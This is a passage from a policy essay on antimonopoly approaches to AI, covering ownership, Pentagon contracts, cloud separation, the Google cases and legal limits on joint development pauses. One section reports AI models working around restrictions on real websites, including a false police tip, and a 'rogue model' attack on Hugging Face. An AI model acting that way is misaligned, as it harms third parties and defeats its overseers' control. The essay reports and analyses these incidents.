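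Doctorow makes that argument, and the episode's description does not attribute it to Stoller. The description also lists as a topic how AI is "a fundamentally solipsistic technology" that distances people from one another. This complaint is about the technology itself, so it might apply to a worker-owned chatbot as much as to OpenAI's.

### Could AI harm democracy under any owner?

Matthew Butterick, a designer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, calls AI "inherently political technology" in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it works as intended, even without malicious users, and he assumes that it will broadly improve material well-being in the near term. In his view, AI only has to amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital, and the change might be irreversible.

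Work is one way this could happen. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI does more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and everyone else loses bargaining power even if goods become cheaper. Replacing a reckless owner with a responsible one would not prevent this.

A defender of the control thesis can answer that the harm Butterick predicts depends on who owns AI. He expects AI to do harm by concentrating capital further, and law can change how capital is distributed. The same technology might do much less damage in a country where many people owned it or shared in its returns.

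This is a good answer if the law acts in time. If AI concentrates wealth faster than legislatures disperse it, the winners may become strong enough to block any correction, as Brandeis feared large corporations would. How fast AI concentrates wealth depends partly on how capable it is and how many workers it can replace. Butterick's argument therefore refutes the idea that AI's properties hardly matter, but it does not refute the weak reading. He largely agrees with Stoller about what has gone wrong so far. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) writes that the United States has laws that can address AI but lacks officials willing to enforce them against AI companies.

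### What if the owner is not in control?

"Control" can mean the control that shareholders and managers have over an AI company, or the control that the company is supposed to have over its models. The thesis is about who controls the company, but recent accidents suggest that companies don't reliably control their models.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

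OpenAI has had a more serious accident. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* describes lawmakers' interest in "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models, and refers to OpenAI's "rogue model". OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with different owners, yet both lost control of a model in a similar way. This suggests that the cause lies in the technology, or in methods the whole industry shares, and that a change of owner would not remove it.

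The reply is that owners still decide how much to test, what to release and who bears the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic chose to run tests with live internet access. After these incidents it suspended that access for all internal evaluations, which it could have done earlier. The Philadelphia police, who had no part in Anthropic's choice, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

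Such choices limit the damage from a model that ignores restrictions, but do not make it follow them. They are also harder to make once the model is on sale. A company can test a model without internet access, but customers who buy an agent to book flights or send email need it to use real websites.

Dispersing control may even make this problem worse. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and companies race because they have rivals. Breaking up three leading developers into six would give more companies a reason to cut testing short. Hanley and Rao reject an antitrust exemption, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. They therefore accept that the pace of development needs governing.

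Open-weight models are the extreme case of dispersed control. Butterick thinks the ones already in circulation are probably powerful enough for motivated users to cause widespread damage. No single owner can recall them, and breaking up their developers would not affect existing copies. What these models can do therefore matters a great deal, even when control of them is widely spread.

### How capability changes the stakes

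If AI could do little, it would hardly matter who controlled it. Few people worry about who owns the leading spreadsheet program. The argument that control of AI is one of the great political questions of the time therefore depends on AI being powerful, or at least on the companies that make it being powerful.

Organized Money has aired doubts about this. In August 2026 Dayen and Stoller (2026) interviewed Gary Marcus, a scientist and longstanding critic of the claims made for language models. According to the episode's description, the technology "still feels stuck in the mud", and the discussion covers "the recent hype for AI 'hacks' and math breakthroughs". It is unclear from the description whether these phrases reflect the views of Marcus, Stoller or Dayen.

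Doubts about AI's mathematical ability have not held up. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 5, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers, using a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, but the proof lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves only about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

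Three weeks later, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November but objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that earlier human work had not received proper credit. In December, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

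These results go far beyond what AI could do when Stoller compared it to the wheel. The same issue of POLITICO's newsletter reported that Google DeepMind had used a language model to solve an open mathematical problem. The researchers on that project, FunSearch, set up the problem with the solution missing and prompted the model to write code to fill the gap.

Part of the Marcus episode fits the later events better. Its description credits recent progress to combining language models with older symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. The programs that checked the Yang–Mills proof are symbolic systems. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can verify the answer, so success there does not guarantee as much success in running a hospital.

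Greater capability makes both the technology's properties and control over it matter more. Two of these results came from models that Anthropic, a private company, had not released, so the public could not use their abilities and learned of them only when the company chose to publish. Asking whether control or capability matters more is a little like asking whether a field's length or width contributes more to its area, because the effect of each depends on the other.

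The weak reading is about what citizens can decide, so it does not depend on an exact comparison. Citizens can change who may own a model and what its owner must do, but they cannot vote on whether it will be able to prove a theorem. Companies can also have great political power without an impressive product, since the money behind the AI boom is real even if the boom is a bubble. This defence would fail if developers built a superintelligence they could not control, as Coxon and Hubinger argue they may. Once it existed, it would matter little who had built it. Who controlled AI would matter before then, when someone could still decide not to build it.

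### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military uses of Claude tested these ideas in 2026. Anthropic's contract originally required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January the Pentagon asked to drop that condition and use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It refused Anthropic's request for a guarantee that the military would not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human in the loop.

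Wildeford reports in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Claude was then the only frontier AI system known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline for unrestricted access. Hegseth threatened that if Amodei refused, he would cancel the contract and either designate the company a "supply-chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would imply that the government could not do without it, which conflicts with designating it too dangerous to buy.

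Anthropic did not give way. The government cancelled the $200 million contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Fortune (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) points out that the government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, as Zvi notes in *AI #162*. In August a federal court in California ruled that a designation of the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according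 to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Stoller is not known to have commented on the dispute, and his framework supports both sides. A private company was limiting what an elected government's military could do, a form of the private rule that neo-Brandeisians oppose. Wildeford thinks the Pentagon's strategy is terrible but its principle is legitimate. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance can also agree to help, and voters have no say in either decision.

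But neo-Brandeisians also fear the union of state and corporate power, and a government that punishes suppliers for refusing its demands will be left with only those that comply. Platformer compares the ultimatum to an earlier case where Republican attorneys general accused the federal government of pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected that case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not settle how far the government may coerce a private company.

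More competition would help the Pentagon more than it would help citizens. Schneier on Security describes the original disagreement as normal bargaining, in which a company sets its terms and the buyer can go elsewhere. With several good suppliers, the Pentagon would not have depended on Claude, and an antimonopolist would welcome that. But the Pentagon could then have given the work to whichever company accepted use for "all lawful purposes", without the limits Anthropic wanted.

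Having Congress limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, whichever company supplies the software, would be most consistent with the antimonopoly framework. That would take the decision away from both Amodei and Hegseth. Legislators would still have to understand what AI can do. Collecting and reading millions of people's records once required more analysts than any agency could hire. A law that relied on that limit would permit far more surveillance once software could do the reading.

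## What would the framework have governments do about AI?

Stoller's best-documented advice on AI is to apply existing law, one industry at a time. Other writers have produced more detailed plans. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) set out a programme for each layer of the AI supply chain. They thank Stoller, among others, for conversations and suggestions, but that doesn't mean he endorses the programme.

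Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits brought after the harm. They argue that governments can regulate AI despite the common worry that it changes too fast, because the basic structure of its supply chain stays fairly stable as new models appear. A rule about who may own which parts of the chain would not go out of date with each model. They also argue that waiting gives companies time to entrench their economic and political power.

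### Mergers and partnerships

The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government block the purchase of a company, or of shares in one, if the deal may substantially lessen competition. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, warned in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025) that big technology companies might ask officials to overlook their purchases of young competitors.

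Some deals have similar effects without being mergers. A cloud company can license a start-up's model and hire its engineers, leaving little of the start-up behind. Competitors can also form joint ventures. *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’* (Tully, 2025) reports a Yale expert's argument that the companies' joint data-center venture violates antitrust law. Defenders of such ventures usually argue that they add capacity no partner would have built alone. Blocking sales of start-ups can also discourage investment, since investors often fund them hoping a larger company will buy them.

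### Separating cloud computing from models

A structural separation limits the lines of business a company may enter. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which generally barred railroads from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. Without that rule, a railroad that owned a coal mine could charge rival mines more or delay their coal. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications, so that cloud companies would sell computing power to everyone as a commodity, like electricity.

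Suppose a cloud company spends $6 on the computing for a batch of work and charges a model maker $10 for it. The model maker has $2 of other costs, so it must charge its customers at least $12 to break even. The cloud company also sells a rival model with the same $2 of other costs. Its total cost is $8, so it can earn $3 by charging $11, a price the model maker cannot match without losing money.

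The cloud company would have earned $4 by selling the computing and leaving the customer to the model maker. Undercutting the model maker therefore costs it $1 a batch, which makes sense only if it expects to raise prices after the model maker fails, or to sell the customer something else. Chicago School economists doubt that companies often take that risk.

After a separation, the cloud company no longer has a model of its own to favour, and that model's new owner also pays $10 for computing. Both model makers now need to charge $12, so customers lose the $11 price, much as shoppers would have lost the chain store's cheap tomatoes under Patman's law. The cloud company can still raise its price to both model makers or give one of them a discount.

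Under a nondiscrimination duty, the cloud company keeps its model business but must charge it the same published price for computing as everyone else. The model business now has costs of $12 on paper. The company can still sell at $11, because its $4 profit on the computing more than covers the $1 loss on the model. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check that the model's price covers the published price of computing, and that rivals get chips of the same quality at the same time.

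Narechania and Sitaraman consider such duties second best because it is much easier to see whether a company owns a model than whether it treats a rival fairly. But they would combine the duty with separation, to stop a separated cloud company from favouring some customers over others, and they note that regulators have sometimes set prices too. If a regulator capped the price of computing at $7, the independent model maker could charge as little as $9.

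Separation would remove Google's reason to disadvantage Anthropic, but a strict version would also bar Google from investing in it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both relied on money from cloud companies, so an earlier ban on such investments might have left fewer independent model makers to protect.

### Equal access to models and platforms

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt report, proposes a similar duty for model makers that sell other companies access to their models. The idea comes from net neutrality, the rule that broadband providers must treat all internet traffic alike. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding tool, Claude Code, and also sells its models to companies that make competing tools. A Brookings article warns that such a supplier can restrict how its competitors use a model or cut them off, and suggests that Congress or the states could forbid this.

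The case for this duty is weaker than the case for regulating cloud companies, because a tool maker can switch between several good models. The duty could also conflict with safety, since a model maker needs to refuse customers who want to build weapons. But any exception for dangerous uses could become an excuse for refusing a competitor. Depending on its exceptions, a duty to serve everyone might have prevented Anthropic from limiting how the Pentagon used its models.

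The question of access also applies to AI agents, which are useful only if they can access websites. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would let people choose an agent to act for them online, according to DLA Piper (2026). Platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to give these agents access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms.

The Open Markets Institute is more concerned about whose interests the agent serves. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* announces a June 2026 report in which Sally Hubbard argues that agents should either work for their users or disclose that they work for a corporation. Her recommendations include fiduciary duties, according to StreamingMeme's *Open Markets Institute Warns Policymakers* (2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first. An agent under that duty could not book its user a worse hotel just because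 the hotel paid the agent's maker a commission.

### Ordinary liability

Stoller's own approach is closest to ordinary liability, under which a company is liable for fraud, negligence or a defective product whether or not it used AI. A patient who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could sue the chatbot's maker without a new AI regulator. Courts have long experience with such claims, and the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful.

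Liability works poorly for very large harms. A company cannot pay damages greater than its worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Senate negotiators have considered both liability and prevention in a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

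### Refusing bailouts

The Open Markets Institute does not want governments to repeat for AI the 2008 bank bailouts that prompted *Goliath*. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer, who wrote the institute's report on the subject, borrows law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. An overt bailout uses public money in what everyone recognises as a rescue, while a covert one achieves a rescue by changing or relaxing a rule, for example by letting a dominant company buy a failing competitor.

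Scherer's example is the airlines, which Congress gave money after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When the money was not enough, regulators let them merge, and he blames the mergers for higher prices and worse service. If an AI developer ran out of money, selling it to Google or Microsoft would likewise save its investors at no visible cost to taxpayers.

Refusing the sale would not necessarily preserve a competitor, since the developer might close. Officials would also have to decide quickly, because the developer's chips could lose most of their value during a long search for a better buyer. Scherer points out that the cables of bankrupt telephone companies kept their value because optical fibre lasts for decades, but AI chips may be obsolete within two or three years.

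The institute also rejects a proposal for the government to take shares in AI companies. FitzGerald's newsletter argued in November 2026 that the idea is "fundamentally unworkable".

### The Google search case

Stoller expected the antitrust cases against Google to shape the future of AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default on their devices, according to Fortune (2025). AI influenced the remedies he chose a year later, and the case has so far had a smaller effect on AI.

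Mehta's ruling of September 2, 2025 ended Google's exclusive agreements and required it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser or the Android operating system, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) reports. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* calls this the most consequential part of the ruling, because those payments were central to the case and total tens of billions of dollars a year.

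Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). He found that chatbots were not close to replacing search but might become serious competitors, so he preferred to let the market work. He also wanted to stop Google from monopolising the new market, and FGS Global quotes him as saying that Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for its AI products.

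Stoller's employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, objected strongly to the ruling. In *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta’s Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025), it complained that Google could still use YouTube, Android and its AI model Gemini to favour its own services. It compared the ruling to sentencing a bank robber to write a thank-you note. This is the organisation's position, and only indirect evidence of Stoller's.

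Other antitrust specialists thought Mehta was right. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) defends his refusal to order a break-up and largely praises him for fitting the remedy to the offence. The offence was a set of contracts, so on this principle a court should start by changing them. Mehta also said he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover, according to The Verge Today.

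Events since the ruling give each side some support. ChatGPT is a serious competitor to Google, as Mehta expected. But Gemini has taken consumers from ChatGPT, so Google has also gained from the technology that was expected to threaten it. Gemini's gains may be due to a better product or to the advantages Mehta let Google keep.

Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it competed on the merits and wants the court to throw out the verdict, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

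In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google in a separate case about advertising technology. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons". Federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

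The search case began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the courts still haven't settled it. This delay supports Narechania and Sitaraman's preference for rules made in advance. However, a legislature would have to pass those rules, and Congress has put more effort into stopping the states from regulating AI than into passing such rules itself.

### Who may regulate AI?

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Senators shortened the moratorium to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, says the moratorium was unprecedented because it would have preempted so much state law and put nothing in its place. In November Republicans tried again, this time through the annual defence bill.

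Later proposals offered federal rules in return for preempting state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal framework that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The Senate draft of September 2026, which includes a duty of care, would also override state AI laws. The debate in Congress has therefore shifted from whether to override state laws without setting federal rules to which federal rules would justify overriding them.

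Stoller's framework gives reasons to oppose broad federal preemption of state AI laws, though this is an inference, not a report of his position. AI companies could influence one legislature more easily than fifty, and he already accuses them of writing their own rules. Brandeis argued in a 1932 dissent that a state should be free to try economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. The Open Markets Institute has defended one such experiment, a California law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data.

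But states that want data centers could also compete by loosening their rules, as New Jersey once did to attract corporations. Bullock suggests a compromise in which federal law preempts state law only on the subjects it regulates. A federal law on the safety of advanced models could replace state laws on that subject, but would leave state rules for self-driving cars in place.

### Would break-ups help China?

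Opponents of break-ups argue that the United States needs its largest companies to stay ahead of China. Khan replied in February 2025, soon after a new model from DeepSeek alarmed Silicon Valley. She called DeepSeek a "canary in the coal mine", a warning that American companies had become vulnerable because they faced too little competition at home.

Khan supports this with the history of Boeing, which a former White House adviser called a "de facto national champion". In 1997 the government let Boeing absorb its last American rival, and she blames the merger for damaging Boeing's culture and contributing to its safety problems. By contrast, she credits the antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft with helping to create the conditions for Silicon Valley's success. Like Stoller, she argues that Google was slow to act on one of its own inventions, in her example the transformer, the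 design behind today's language models.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit her argument that outsiders make the breakthroughs, but both needed computing power and money from the tech giants, and Google has since caught up with them. DeepSeek's success weakens the case for protecting American giants, but it does not show that breaking them up would produce better models.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

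A different objection is that competition makes AI more dangerous. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a "race to the bottom on safety". Antimonopoly tools would affect this race differently. Separating cloud companies from models would not necessarily create new developers, but guaranteeing equal access to scarce chips would help more companies build advanced models.

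Developers could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law may forbid it. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours. Six days later, paying users of their chatbots sued. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the users object to an agreement that would give all subscribers less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

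*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives the fullest account of the legal problem with a joint pause. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement of that kind. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

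Felstead considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, it faces little legal risk but has little reason to trust the others. A binding agreement with inspections and penalties would work better, but those features would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had restrained trade.

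AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao share that suspicion from an antimonopoly perspective. It is reasonable, because companies that write the terms of a pause could choose limits that their own models already meet and newcomers would struggle to meet.

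Felstead also opposes a general exemption. His cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law also fits the antimonopoly framework, since elected officials would set the limits. But in June he thought no such law was imminent, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would be quicker, but it would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

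States might act sooner. An article listed on ProMarket's *Big Tech* page argues that states can help developers slow down without the federal government. Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises, so a state could in principle run a pause itself. If Congress preempted state AI laws, it might close that route.
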